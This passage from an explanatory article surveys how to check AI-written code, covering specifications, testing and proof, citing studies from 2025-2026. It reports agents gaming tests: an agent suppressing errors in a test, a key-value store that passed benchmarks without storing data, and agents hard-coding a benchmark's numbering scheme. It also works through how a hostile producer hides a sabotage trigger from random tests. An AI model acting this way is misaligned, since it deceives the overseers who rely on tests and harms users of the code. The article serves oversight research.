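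They then inspected some of the successes by hand, choosing five at random for each language and source of tasks. Roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications poorly translated from another language, so about a quarter of the inspected successes had solved a different task from the one intended. The sample was small, at most about 125 programs, and included only solved tasks. Weak specifications are probably over-represented in it because they are easier to satisfy.

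The results in *Verified but Vacuous* are more striking but also easier to misread. Vempaty and colleagues distinguish three levels at which verification can fail:

1. The verifier rejects the proof.
2. The verifier accepts it, but no postcondition in the program refers to a definition in the separate specification file.
3. The postcondition has this tie to a named specification, but the specification does not capture the requirement.

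To measure the second kind of failure, they reran a method other researchers published in 2025, using Claude Opus 4.7. They made ten attempts at each of the 164 short Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition tied to a named specification. The shares on two other sets of problems were 2.7% and 2.3%.

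Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing tie does not by itself show that a specification is empty. A programmer can write a sound postcondition directly beside the code, and a named definition can be trivially true. But this caveat explains little of the gap, because only 3.4% of the accepted HumanEval programs had a postcondition without a tie, while 94.7% had no postcondition at all. For those programs, Dafny checked properties such as whether the program would finish, but proved no general claim about its result. The cause was probably the prompt, whose example put the expected results in statements that Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. The code itself was mostly good, with 92.6% of all attempts passing HumanEval's basic tests, but "verified" was a misleading measure of success.

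For failures at the third level, Vempaty and colleagues examined their own system, which releases a component as verified only if it has the tie. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.48% (124 of 1,080) and 14.82% (229 of 1,545) of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are the obvious explanation, but faults in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or in the tests, could produce the same failures, and the study does not separate these causes. Of the 1,316 programs in the second set that passed both the proof and the tests, only 41% passed further checks, which included running the postcondition on good and bad examples. Many working programs therefore had specifications that those checks could not confirm.

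### Models that write specifications

People could ask AI models to write the specifications from a plain description. Several 2026 studies tested this, and their results differ widely, mostly because they measured success differently.

Agarwal and colleagues asked models to write Verus specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. They extended Verus to turn specifications into runnable code, then tested each specification on valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and wrong outputs. Many cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break one another's programs. A specification had to give the right verdict on every case. Gemini 3.1 Pro managed this for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three models with downloadable weights managed 22–26%. The study dates from May 2026, so the best current models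 probably do better.

GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 77% if the test had included only cases that a specification should accept, so many of its failures came from accepting cases it should have rejected. Being able to write a program also did not guarantee that the model could specify it. Among 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification, it solved 153 when asked for ordinary code.

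Yang and colleagues report much lower scores, from 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.05% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They used the HumanEval problems and Rocq, a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs and checking them mechanically. A specification counted only if an AI prover could show that it accepted every good example and could not show that it accepted any of ten bad ones. These scores are a poor guide to the quality of the specifications. The same prover could show that all the good examples were accepted for only 30.49% of Yang and colleagues' own expert-written specifications, hardly more than for Gemini's. As they point out, a successful proof is reliable evidence, but a failed one may mean that the specification is wrong or that the prover was not good enough. Many of the models' specifications failed before the proof stage because they were not valid Rocq.

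Usually, however, an overseer has a program that a verifier has accepted along with a specification written by a model. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 such cases, checking whether each specification was trivial, running it on examples, and comparing it with a reference specification. It found that 42.3% passed all three checks and 53.5% failed at least one. But in more than half of those failures, the only evidence was an unsuccessful attempt to prove that the specification matched the reference, which is ambiguous for the reason Yang and colleagues give. About 24% of all the specifications had a concrete counterexample or a proof of triviality, which is the safer figure for the failure rate. The models included older ones such as GPT-4o.

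Wang and colleagues also found that a higher acceptance rate did not reliably mean better specifications. With GPT-4o, the AutoVerus method got 77.0% of its programs accepted, compared with 73.4% for the StarVerus method. But 12.6% of AutoVerus's specifications had a postcondition that any output would meet, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's.

All these tests used small, self-contained programs. Tolmach and Klaus report that the team behind the SysMoBench benchmark asked Claude to specify part of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude produced essentially the specification from the appendix of the research paper whose algorithm Etcd implements. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, specifications in that benchmark scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real system. *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis* presents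 a system for large C++ codebases that infers specifications from the code as well as from descriptions. Using the code helps the specification match the real system, but if the code is faulty, the specification may include its faults. For example, a specification inferred from the program that always returns 0 would require the answer 0.

### Testing the specification

The most direct way to test a postcondition is to run it on examples, as Agarwal and colleagues did. For [5, 3, 7], it should accept 7 and reject wrong answers such as 0. The specification that requires only a non-negative result fails this test because it accepts 0. But 0 breaks both parts of the correct postcondition, since it is not in the list and is smaller than numbers that are. If someone left out either part, the other would still reject 0, and the test would not reveal the omission. The answers 9 and 5 are better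 tests because 9 breaks only the first part and 5 breaks only the second.

To measure how much such tests miss, Wang and colleagues made 943 small changes to specifications that matched their references. The examples caught 82% of the changes, including 334 of the 415 that loosened a postcondition. Many of the misses had the cause just described. In one task, they deleted the requirement that a number N be greater than 0, but every invalid input in the test set also broke some other requirement. The examples caught none of the 72 changes that tightened a postcondition, because all the correct outputs came from running a reference program and the tightened postconditions still allowed those outputs. When a task has several right answers, the test set therefore needs to include some that the reference program would not return.

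Another remedy is to plant a fault in a correct program and run the verifier again, which *MutDafny* (2025) automates for Dafny. If the faulty program still passes, the specification may be too weak. For example, if a specification requires only that the result be in the list, the verifier could still accept a program in which `n > best` has been changed to `n < best`, even though it now returns the smallest number. Some passes are false alarms. Changing the comparison to `n >= best` also passes, but only because the program still returns the largest number. The method can also miss a weak specification, since the faulty program may fail only because the old proof no longer fits it. An earlier tool, IronSpec, alters the specification instead, and found two faults in the specifications of 14 Dafny methods.

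A verifier can also check for triviality by trying to prove that no input meets the precondition or that every output meets the postcondition. A successful proof shows that the specification is trivial, but few bad specifications are that extreme. Wang and colleagues found only 104 such specifications among the 7,081 accepted cases. The postcondition "at least 0" would pass this check, because an output of -1 fails it.

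The remaining approach is to compare the specification with the code and with the plain description, on the theory that three accounts of the same task are unlikely to share a mistake. An AI model can do this with little effort, but it may misread the description in the same way as the model that wrote the specification. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 (26%) of the 191 that Agarwal and colleagues had shown to be wrong. If engineers have written a formal model of the program, they can run the program and the formal model on the same generated inputs and look for differences, as Tolmach and Klaus recommend. This catches some errors with little effort, but agreement on those inputs does not prove that the two are equivalent, and it gives no assurance that the program does what people want.

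Comparing a specification with a trusted reference covers every input, but somebody has to check the reference. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 of their 762 references that looked suspicious and found apparent defects in 36. One reference, for a program that returns the smallest number in an array, omitted the requirement that the result be in the array. Eleven accepted specifications from five models included that requirement, so the comparison marked all eleven as failures. After Wang and colleagues repaired the reference, ten of the eleven specifications matched it.

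### Verifying the whole system

Even when a program has a good specification, a proof about the program's text assumes a definition of the programming language, which can be as long as a book and must also be trusted. A compiler then translates the program into machine instructions, and a processor carries them out. In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, the MIT computer scientist Adam Chlipala argues that verifying the compiler and the processor as well leaves fewer specifications to trust, although it may seem to add more that people could get wrong.

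Suppose a program tries to read the 101st item of a list of 100. The programmer may have assumed that this returns a harmless default value. But in a language such as C, the compiler may optimize the program as if such a read never happens, and may even delete safety checks as a result. If the programmer and the compiler's developers proved their parts correct under different definitions of the language, both proofs could be valid and the system could still fail.

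Joining the proofs removes this risk. Engineers prove that any circuit matching a hardware description H carries out the instruction set correctly, that the compiler's output behaves as the language definition prescribes, and that the program meets its specification S under that definition. Together these proofs establish that any circuit matching H satisfies S when it runs the compiled program. Because this conclusion doesn't depend on the instruction set or the language definition being right, an error in either one will make a proof fail or have no effect on whether S is satisfied. People who want to rely on the result need to read only S and H, though they still have to trust the software that checks the proof.

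The logic is sound, and Chlipala has worked on small systems that follow it. One controls a lightbulb over the internet, and a single proof covers all its digital parts, including the processor. Another opens a garage door for the holder of a secret key, though its proof covers only the software. But the method requires all the proofs to fit together, preferably in one proof system, and Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* describes verified systems as still rare, expensive and mostly isolated from one another. An error in a middle layer can also affect anything S leaves out, such as how long the program takes.

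The larger limit is that S and H must still be right. If S requires only a number that is at least 0, the proof guarantees only that the whole stack delivers such a number. Chlipala accepts that the top-level specification remains hard to get right, and that existing proofs of this kind assume perfect knowledge of whatever lies beneath the system, knowledge that AI agents in the real world will not have.

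The wider proof can catch the weather station's mistake only if the description of the thermometer includes the 999 it records when it fails. Suppose S requires the station to report the highest temperature of the day. If the 999 is in the description, the proof fails because the program could report 999 as a temperature, and the engineers discover the mistake. Otherwise, the proof succeeds and the station still reports 999.

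## Testing: what a pass shows and what it misses

Most programs have neither a formal specification nor a proof, and people judge them mainly by running them. A test needs an input and a test oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether the result is right. The main kinds of test differ in where the inputs and the oracle come from.

A common beginner's mistake in the largest-number program makes a good test case for them:

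```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

This version starts from 0 instead of the first number in the list. It gives the right answer whenever the list contains 0 or a positive number, but returns 0 if every number is negative.

### Four kinds of test

A unit test runs a small part of a program on an input someone chose and compares the result with a known answer, such as 8 for [3, 8, 5]. The faulty program passes that test. The list [-4, -2] would expose the fault, but a programmer who thought of negative numbers would probably not have started from 0. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues point out in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that developers who overlook a case when testing have probably overlooked it in the code too. Unit tests are quick and easy to read, and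 they work best for cases people already know matter, such as a bug they have just fixed.

In a property-based test, the tester writes a rule and describes the allowed inputs, and software generates the examples. With Hypothesis, a testing library for Python, it looks like this:

```
@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1))
def test_largest(numbers):
    r = largest(numbers)
    assert r in numbers
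    assert all(n <= r for n in numbers)
```

The first line expresses the precondition and the two assertions express the postcondition. Hypothesis would soon try a list of negative numbers, find that 0 is not in it, and shorten the example to something like [-1]. This kind of test works well when someone can state what a right answer looks like. But a weak property, like a weak specification, can let wrong code pass. Maaz and colleagues' example of a sorting test checks only that the output is in ascending order, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

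Maaz and colleagues built an agent that infers properties from a program's code and documentation and writes tests for them. They ran it on more than 100 popular Python packages, and it produced 984 bug reports. They reviewed 50 by hand and judged 56% to be real bugs. Of the reports a model ranked highest, 86% were real. In one case, a NumPy function returned negative random numbers from a distribution that has only positive ones. In another run, a test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed errors. The agent noticed this when reviewing its work, and without the wrapper the test failed and revealed a bug.

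Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and checks for behaviour that would be wrong in almost any program, such as a crash or a read outside the program's memory. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them further. The method suits programs that read files or messages from untrusted sources. It needs no knowledge of what the program is for, so it finds nothing wrong with the version that starts from 0, which never crashes on a list of numbers. Fuzz tests can also be a starting point for proofs, as in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

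Differential testing gives the same input to two programs that do the same job and compares their outputs. Here, the second program could sort the list and take the last number, and the two would disagree on [-1]. *Differential Testing* (nchika, 2026) traces the spread of the name to a 1998 paper by McKeeman. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) recommends writing a simple, slow version of an algorithm to check the fast one. To demonstrate, matklad wrote a small fuzzer for a Rust text-matching library and found a known bug in an old release, and a second bug. matklad calls this weak evidence because a bug is easier to find when you already know it is there.

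Differential testing is the natural choice when a trusted older or simpler version of the program exists. It cannot expose a mistake that both programs share. For example, both would return 999 for the weather station with the broken thermometer. Two programs written by the same AI model may well share a misreading of the task.

### What a run of passes supports

If a program passes all n tests, and the test inputs were drawn independently from the same source as the inputs it meets in use, its failure rate in use is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 passes, the bound is 0.03%. The rule follows from the chance that a program with failure rate p passes all n tests, which is (1 − p)ⁿ, or at most e^(−pn). If p is 3/n or more, that chance is at most e⁻³, or just under 5%.

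The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound. It is not the chance that this particular program is that reliable, which also depends on how good the producer's programs usually are. A failure rate of 0.03% may also be too high. At that rate, a program that runs a million times a day could fail 300 times a day, and lowering the bound to one in a billion takes three billion passes.

The bound also holds only for inputs like those in the test. Suppose the weather station measures in Celsius, and its engineers use data from 10,000 summer days to test the version that starts from 0. Every test passes, but in January the program reports a high of 0 on every day that stays below freezing.

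In *I checked Clojure's core with Lean and differential testing*, Yamashita (2026) ran 3 million random operations on the hash maps of two programming languages, Clojure and Java, and found no mismatch. A hash map stores values under keys. The operations came in 2,000 sequences of 1,500, and each operation depends on earlier ones in its sequence. The rule of three therefore applies to the sequences, and it gives a failure rate below 3/2,000, or 0.15%, per sequence. Applying it to the 3 million operations would wrongly give a rate below one in a million per operation.

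But Yamashita also reports a fault in the same hash map that can make a stored value impossible to look up. It appears when someone removes a key by passing an object that is equal to the key but has a different hash, the number that determines where the map puts a key. The random sequences evidently never included that combination.

### Faults that random inputs miss

Some faults survive for years because they occur only under very specific conditions. Yamashita found one, dating from 2010, in Clojure's code for combining the items of a certain type of list. The operation never finishes if the list originally had 65,505 or more items and the program has dropped one from the front. A test generator that makes lists of a few hundred items will never find this fault.

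SQLite, a database engine with a reputation for very few bugs, also had a fault from 2010 that its developers fixed only in 2026. The fault occurred only when two operations overlapped within a very short time. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, quotes the developers as saying they could never reproduce it organically. They had to add special code to SQLite to trigger the fault and confirm the fix.

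A hostile producer can make a fault as rare as it likes. It could take the correct largest-number program and change the last line:

```
    return best * (numbers[0] != 7306281945520183764)
```

Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0, so the program returns the right answer unless the list starts with that one number, when it returns 0. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, different 64-bit numbers. If each test uses a list that starts with a random one, a million tests have a chance of about 10⁶/2⁶⁴, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, of finding the fault. Trying every value at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years.

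The rule of three is still correct here, because the failure rate on random inputs is tiny. But an attacker who knows the number will not choose inputs at random. Random testing can therefore show that a program rarely fails in ordinary use, but it gives almost no protection against sabotage. Some fuzzers try constants found in the code, which would expose this trigger. The producer could respond by storing only a cryptographic hash of the number, which nobody can feasibly reverse.

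### Coverage and mutation testing

Passes mean little without good tests, so engineers also measure the test suite. Coverage is the share of a program's lines, or of the branches between them, that the tests run. Low coverage is much more informative than high coverage, because a test cannot expose a fault in code it never runs but can still miss one in code it does run. For example, testing the version that starts from 0 on the single list [3, 8, 5] runs every line and makes the comparison come out both true and false, yet misses the fault. The sabotaged program also reaches full coverage, because its trigger is inside a line that always runs.

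Coverage also doesn't measure the quality of a test's oracle, the check that decides whether the output is correct. A test that runs the program and checks only that it returned a result gets as much coverage as one that checks whether the result is right. An AI agent that has to raise coverage can therefore write tests that check almost nothing.

Mutation testing is harder to satisfy this way. It does for tests what MutDafny does for specifications. A tool plants small faults in copies of the program, called mutants, and counts how many fail at least one test. If the suite contains only [3, 8, 5] and the tool changes the correct program to start from 0, the mutant passes, which shows that the suite needs a list of negative numbers.

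A surviving mutant can even draw attention to sabotage. Changing the trigger number in the sabotaged program affects no test result, so a tester who looked into that survivor would read the suspicious line. But a large program may have thousands of survivors, and some are as harmless as the change from `>` to `>=`, which no test can catch. Running the whole suite for every mutant is also slow. Mutants imitate small slips in existing code, so a suite can score perfectly even when the producer left out a feature.

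Neither measure shows whether the expected answers in the tests are right. If someone runs the version that starts from 0 on [-4, -2] and records its answer, 0, as correct, the buggy code will pass that test and a corrected version will fail it.

### The oracle problem

Testers call the difficulty of knowing the right answer the oracle problem. It hardly arises for a program that finds the largest number in a list, because anyone can check the answer against the list. *Testing code when you don't know the right answer* (Leth, 2026) describes a harder case, a program that reads a food journal and lists foods that might be causing the user's symptoms. Neither the user nor Leth knew the right answer. Using the program's current output as the expected answer would only have tested whether later versions gave the same output. Leth instead invented journals in which a chosen food caused the symptoms,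 and checked whether the program found it. The right answer was then known, but success on invented journals is good evidence that the program works on real ones only if the two are similar.

Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, separates rules that every program should follow, such as using memory safely, from rules specific to one program, such as allowing each voter only one vote. Standard tools can detect many breaches of the general rules in any program. Somebody has to supply the specific rules, and they are easy to get wrong. For example, Maaz and colleagues' agent reported that a Python date library sometimes puts Easter on a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the library supports more than one calendar.

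### Anthropic's logic-bug study

A logic bug is a breach of the rules, often unwritten, that a particular program should follow. It usually causes no crash, so a fuzzer has nothing to detect. In Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), researchers compared four ways of using AI models to find such bugs:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the source code and looks for flaws.
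- In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue that the code obeys its rules, and treats any step that fails as a possible bug.
- In fuzzing with AI help, the model supplies checks and a fuzzer generates the inputs.
- In symbolic execution, an engine treats the input as an unknown, works out the conditions under which the program takes each path, and solves them for an input that breaks a rule. The model directs the engine.

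Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, describes the set-up, which used 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine from SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the code from before each fix and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. The researchers graded it by differential testing, with the fixed version as the oracle, so a bug counted as found if an input made the old and fixed versions behave differently. They ran each method three times per bug. In half the trials, they also gave the model the rule that the bug broke.

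| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21, of which the engine confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The two simplest methods did best. Anthropic attributes this to models being good at inferring what code is meant to do, which lets them guess which rule it might break and then test the guess. Fuzzing and symbolic execution can detect a violation only if the rule is supplied as an exact check. Even with the rule supplied, fuzzing found only one bug, presumably because generated inputs rarely trigger the bugs. Of the 13 bugs credited to symbolic execution, the model found most by reading the code.

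The difference between the two columns matters more for oversight. Telling the model which rule to check raised the score of informal proofs from 8 to 21. A supervisor who writes down what a program must do therefore gains a lot even if nobody attempts a formal proof.

The comparison's sample is small and probably disadvantages fuzzing, since projects such as SQLite have been fuzzed for years and the remaining bugs are those that fuzzers miss. Because each run allowed 1,000 inputs, the scores also do not measure how many false alarms a method raises. In code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and the much newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15, but memorization may account for some of the difference. Antipov (2026) points out in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that newer models have memorized some of the old bugs.

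Recall of known bugs cannot explain the discovery of new ones. According to Antipov, informal proofs exposed more than a hundred faults in the eBPF verifier, the part of Linux that decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the operating system's core. One of them, present since 2020, let a local user gain higher privileges. Claude also found dozens of faults in the Rust compiler, which should reject programs that misuse memory. The compiler accepted a five-line program that reads memory after the system has freed it. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, reports that this fault had been there for more than seven years. People rely on both the verifier and the compiler to check programs.

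### Passing the tests without doing the job

AI agents add a further difficulty because they can often see the tests as they write code. Even when an agent doesn't game the tests, code that passes them may need more work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI, reviewed 15 code changes by agents from early 2025 in its *Research Update* (2025). The changes that passed all the human-written tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of work on average before a project could accept them.

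*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a more extreme case from a talk by the computer scientist Ion Stoica at the AI Conference. A coding agent made a key-value store, a simple database, about six times faster, and the result passed the tests, but the database had stopped storing data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each value when the benchmark requested it. Lorica doesn't name the agent or the database, so the story shows that this can happen but not how often.

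The case illustrates two gaps that Stoica and colleagues distinguish. The first is between what people want and what they specify. Nobody had written down that the database must keep whatever values users give it. The second is between test conditions and actual use. The test data were predictable in a way that real data are not. Closing one gap would not necessarily have closed the other.

A formally verified database engine, GenDB-V, shows a similar problem with measurements of speed. Its developers reported that it ran a standard benchmark 22 to 61 times faster than two leading engines. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) explains why ordinary query processing could not achieve this. One of the two rivals, Umbra, runs the benchmark's queries in about 540 milliseconds on a machine that needs about 280 just to read the data from memory, so ordinary processing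 could be only about twice as fast. Most of GenDB-V's gain came from preparing structures for each query in advance. In a seemingly fairer mode, AI agents had written the benchmark's numbering scheme into the code, so the program could calculate where a customer's record would be instead of searching for it. Because the code checks whether the data follow the scheme, the proof of correct answers can stand, but the measured speed is a poor guide to performance on other data.

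The rule of three fails for tests that the producer has seen, because the program may work only on those inputs. Lorica recommends keeping some test cases out of the agent's reach. For the key-value store, a better test would write random values, restart the database and read them back. The values must stay secret until the agent has handed over its code, for the same reason that the coin tosses in Freivalds' test must stay secret.

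## Proving a program correct

Tests are good evidence only while the producer cannot tailor its program to them. A proof doesn't depend on keeping anything secret from the producer, because it covers every input that the specification allows, including any that a hostile producer plans to exploit.

### A worked proof

Here is the largest-number program in Dafny, with the specification from before and three new lines that begin with `invariant`:

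```
method Largest(L: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |L| > 0
  ensures r in L
  ensures forall n :: n in L ==> n <= r
{
  r := L[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |L|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |L|
    invariant r in L
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < k ==> L[j] <= r
  {
    if L[k] > r { r := L[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

L[0] is the first number in the list and |L| is the list's length. The variable k counts the numbers read so far, so L[k] is the next one to read.

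Loops make such proofs difficult. Code without a loop has a fixed number of steps, and a proof can follow them one by one, but this loop runs twice for a list of three numbers and a million times for a list of a million and one. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare worked out the standard solution in the late 1960s, using a loop invariant. This is a statement that is true when the loop begins and that every round keeps true, so it is still true when the loop ends, however many rounds there were. Here the invariant is that k lies between 1 and |L|, that r is in L, and that none of the first k numbers exceeds r. For the list [3, 8, 5], k and r are 1 and 3 at the start, then 2 and 8, then 3 and 8, and the invariant is true each time.

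The proof has five parts:

1. The invariant is true when the loop begins. At that point k is 1 and r is L[0], which is in L. The only number read so far is L[0], and it does not exceed itself. Since the precondition rules out the empty list, k is at most |L|.
2. A round that replaces r keeps the invariant true. In such a round L[k] is greater than r, and r becomes L[k], which is in L. Every earlier number was at most the old r, so it is less than the new one.
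3. A round that leaves r alone also keeps the invariant true. Here L[k] is at most r, and so was every earlier number. In both kinds of round k grows by 1, but it cannot pass |L|, because a round starts only if k is less than |L|.
4. When the loop ends, the postcondition is true. The loop stops only when k is no longer less than |L|, and the invariant limits k to |L|, so the two are equal. The first k numbers are then the whole list, and r is in the list and at least as large as everything in it.
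5. The loop does end, because |L| − k falls by 1 in every round and never drops below 0.

Dafny also has to prove that L[0] and L[k] exist whenever the program reads them. The precondition guarantees this for L[0], and the loop condition guarantees it for L[k].

Software can derive these conditions by working backwards through the program. Suppose the first k numbers must all be at most r after the line `k := k + 1`. Then the first k + 1 numbers must all be at most r before that line. If the preceding line is `r := L[k]`, the first k + 1 numbers must all be at most L[k] before that line runs. This last condition is an ordinary claim about numbers that exist when the round begins, so a solver can try to prove it from the invariant.

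The proof relies on two properties of the whole numbers in the list. If a is at most b and b is less than c, then a is less than c, and any two whole numbers are either equal or one is less than the other. Python has a special value called "not a number", which is not greater than, less than or equal to anything. If a list starts with that value and continues with 5, the Python version returns "not a number". The specification does not cover such a list, so the proof is still valid.

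The same method quickly finds the bugs in the faulty programs. For the version that starts from 0, the solver would have to prove that 0 is in L, which is false when L is [-4, -2]. In the sabotaged version, which returns 0 if the list starts with one particular 19-digit number, the loop is correct but the proof fails at the last line. The solver can find a list that violates the postcondition by setting the first number equal to the one in the code.

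If the producer hid the number behind a cryptographic hash, the solver could not find it. The verifier would still reject the program, because the postcondition is false for some list and so has no valid proof. The supervisor therefore doesn't need to find the fault, which is a large advantage over testing when the producer may be hostile.

But a failed proof does not show that the program is wrong. If someone left out the line `invariant r in L`, the program would work as before, but the remaining invariant would not show that r is in the list when the loop ends. An invariant that claims too much, such as "no number in L exceeds r", also fails, because it is true when the loop ends but usually false when it starts. Finding an invariant of the right strength takes some insight into why the program works, and Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can always find one.

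### Automatic tools and proof assistants

Tools differ mainly in how much of this work they leave to the user.

| Method | What someone must supply | What a success covers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious static analysis | The program | Every input, but only for general faults such as crashes | False alarms |
| Model checking | A program or a model of it, and a property | Every reachable state, or every run up to a chosen length | The number of states grows very fast |
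| Solver-based verifier | A specification, loop invariants and other hints | Every input that the specification covers | The solver may give up without saying whether the program is wrong |
| Proof assistant | A specification and a full proof | Any property that someone can state mathematically | The most labour |

A cautious static analyser finds simple invariants by itself. It might find that k never exceeds |L| and so establish that the program reads nothing outside the list. It would not normally find that r is the largest number so far, because nobody has specified that the program is meant to find the largest number.

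Model checking replaces the invariant with exhaustive search. There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, lists of three 8-bit numbers, and a computer can try them all in seconds. With 64-bit numbers there are 2¹⁹², far too many to try one at a time. Many model checkers therefore describe all the runs up to some length in one large formula and give it to a solver. Checking lists of a single number this way would be enough to expose the sabotaged program. But a program that passes for lists of up to ten numbers could still fail on a list of eleven. Model checking is particularly good for finding faults that depend on the order in which several processes act.

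Dafny and Verus are solver-based verifiers. Their users write a specification and some hints, and a solver tries to prove that the code meets the specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) uses another such verifier, GNATprove, to control AI agents that write security software in SPARK, a version of the language Ada. It treats the agents as unreliable, so they may propose code and annotations but not judge whether these are correct. When the solver cannot prove a condition, the agent gets an exact error message, often with a counterexample, and tries again. The main weakness of these verifiers is their need for hints. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that users must often add loop invariants and other annotations, which requires a knowledge of logic that most developers lack.

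In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, someone writes the proof itself, usually with help from programs that fill in routine steps. This lets people prove much deeper theorems, about compilers, cryptography or whole operating systems. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes proof assistants as the most powerful and trustworthy tools of this kind, but says that even experts find the work slow and error-prone.

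### Proofs supplied by the producer

In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee, then at Carnegie Mellon University, developed a method for running programs from strangers, which they called proof-carrying code. Their early example was the packet filter, a small program that picks out certain network messages. Packet filters run fastest inside the core of the operating system, where a faulty or malicious one could do great damage. Necula and Lee divided the work like this:

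1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy. A filter may read the message and use a small area of memory, but it must leave everything else alone.
2. The producer writes the filter and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's computer works out, from the filter it has actually received, which conditions someone would have to prove.
4. The computer checks that the proof establishes those conditions. If so, it runs the filter with no further checks.

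Because the owner's computer derives the conditions itself, an attacker can't get a program accepted by attaching a valid proof about a different one. If somebody alters the filter in transit, either the proof fails or the altered filter is still safe.

For the largest-number program, the supervisor would write the `requires` and `ensures` lines, and the producer would supply everything else, including the invariant. The supervisor doesn't have to trust the invariant, or even understand it, because a false one makes some condition impossible to prove.

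Linux does not divide the work this way for eBPF, its modern equivalent of the packet filter. The eBPF verifier receives no proof, so it has to determine whether a program is safe. This takes complicated code, which may help explain the many faults that Antipov reported. A program that only checks proofs can be much simpler, although proof checkers have had bugs too.

Proof-carrying code never became common, largely because proofs were hard to write, but it suits AI producers well. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, since it doesn't matter if they make things up. The proof checker rejects the invalid proof and the model tries again. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. This argument is convincing for the proof but not for the specification, where an invented requirement can pass unnoticed.

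A producer that has to supply a proof also has a reason to write code that is easy to reason about. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build verified software, some agents that could choose their own implementation replaced a sorting routine from the reference program with the one in Lean's standard library. The library routine already comes with proofs that its output is in order and contains the same items as the input.

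### The cost of proofs

The operating-system kernel seL4 is the best-known example of how much work proofs used to take. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or roughly half a working day and 23 lines of proof per line of code. The ratio was lower for CompCert, a verified C compiler, but its proofs were still eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny. Because proofs took so much work, they made sense only for small programs that many others depend on.

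AI models first reduced this cost by assisting experts. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was new, Galois found that it could complete many complex steps in a proof assistant by itself but needed an expert to manage the project. Agents have since taken over most of the proof writing. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents proved about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code, in 125,000 lines of Lean. Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer a leading model, did most of the work. The estimated cost was a few dollars per line of Rust, though it varied widely between algorithms and models. The comparison with seL4 is rough, because an operating-system kernel is a different kind of program, but half a day of an expert's time costs far more.

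The agents' proofs were longer than human ones. Length matters less in a proof than in ordinary code because nobody has to read a proof to rely on it, but someone may have to repair it when the program changes. The project therefore used instructions and automation to keep the proofs manageable, and only 14 exceeded 500 lines.

People have mostly kept control of what the agents prove. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,595 agent sessions on one function of liblzma, a widely used compression library. The agents wrote the proofs and updated them to reflect approved changes, while people decided on the specifications and their underlying models. The work also exposed a case of undefined behaviour, where the rules of C do not specify what the code does.

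Attempts to prove a program correct often turn up bugs, because a proof gets stuck wherever the code doesn't do what its specification requires. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize one of Anthropic's software kits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but note that it doesn't show that the code is correct, because the model wrote both the formal description and the theorems about it.

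Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, took more care to check that the formal description matched the real code. CPython is the program that runs almost all Python code, including the largest-number example. Agents copied its functions into Lean line by line and tested every copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving theorems about it. A second agent had to approve each result. By November 2026 the project had 4,071 accepted functions, about 16% of CPython, and had led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of these were for faults that let ordinary code crash Python or corrupt its memory.

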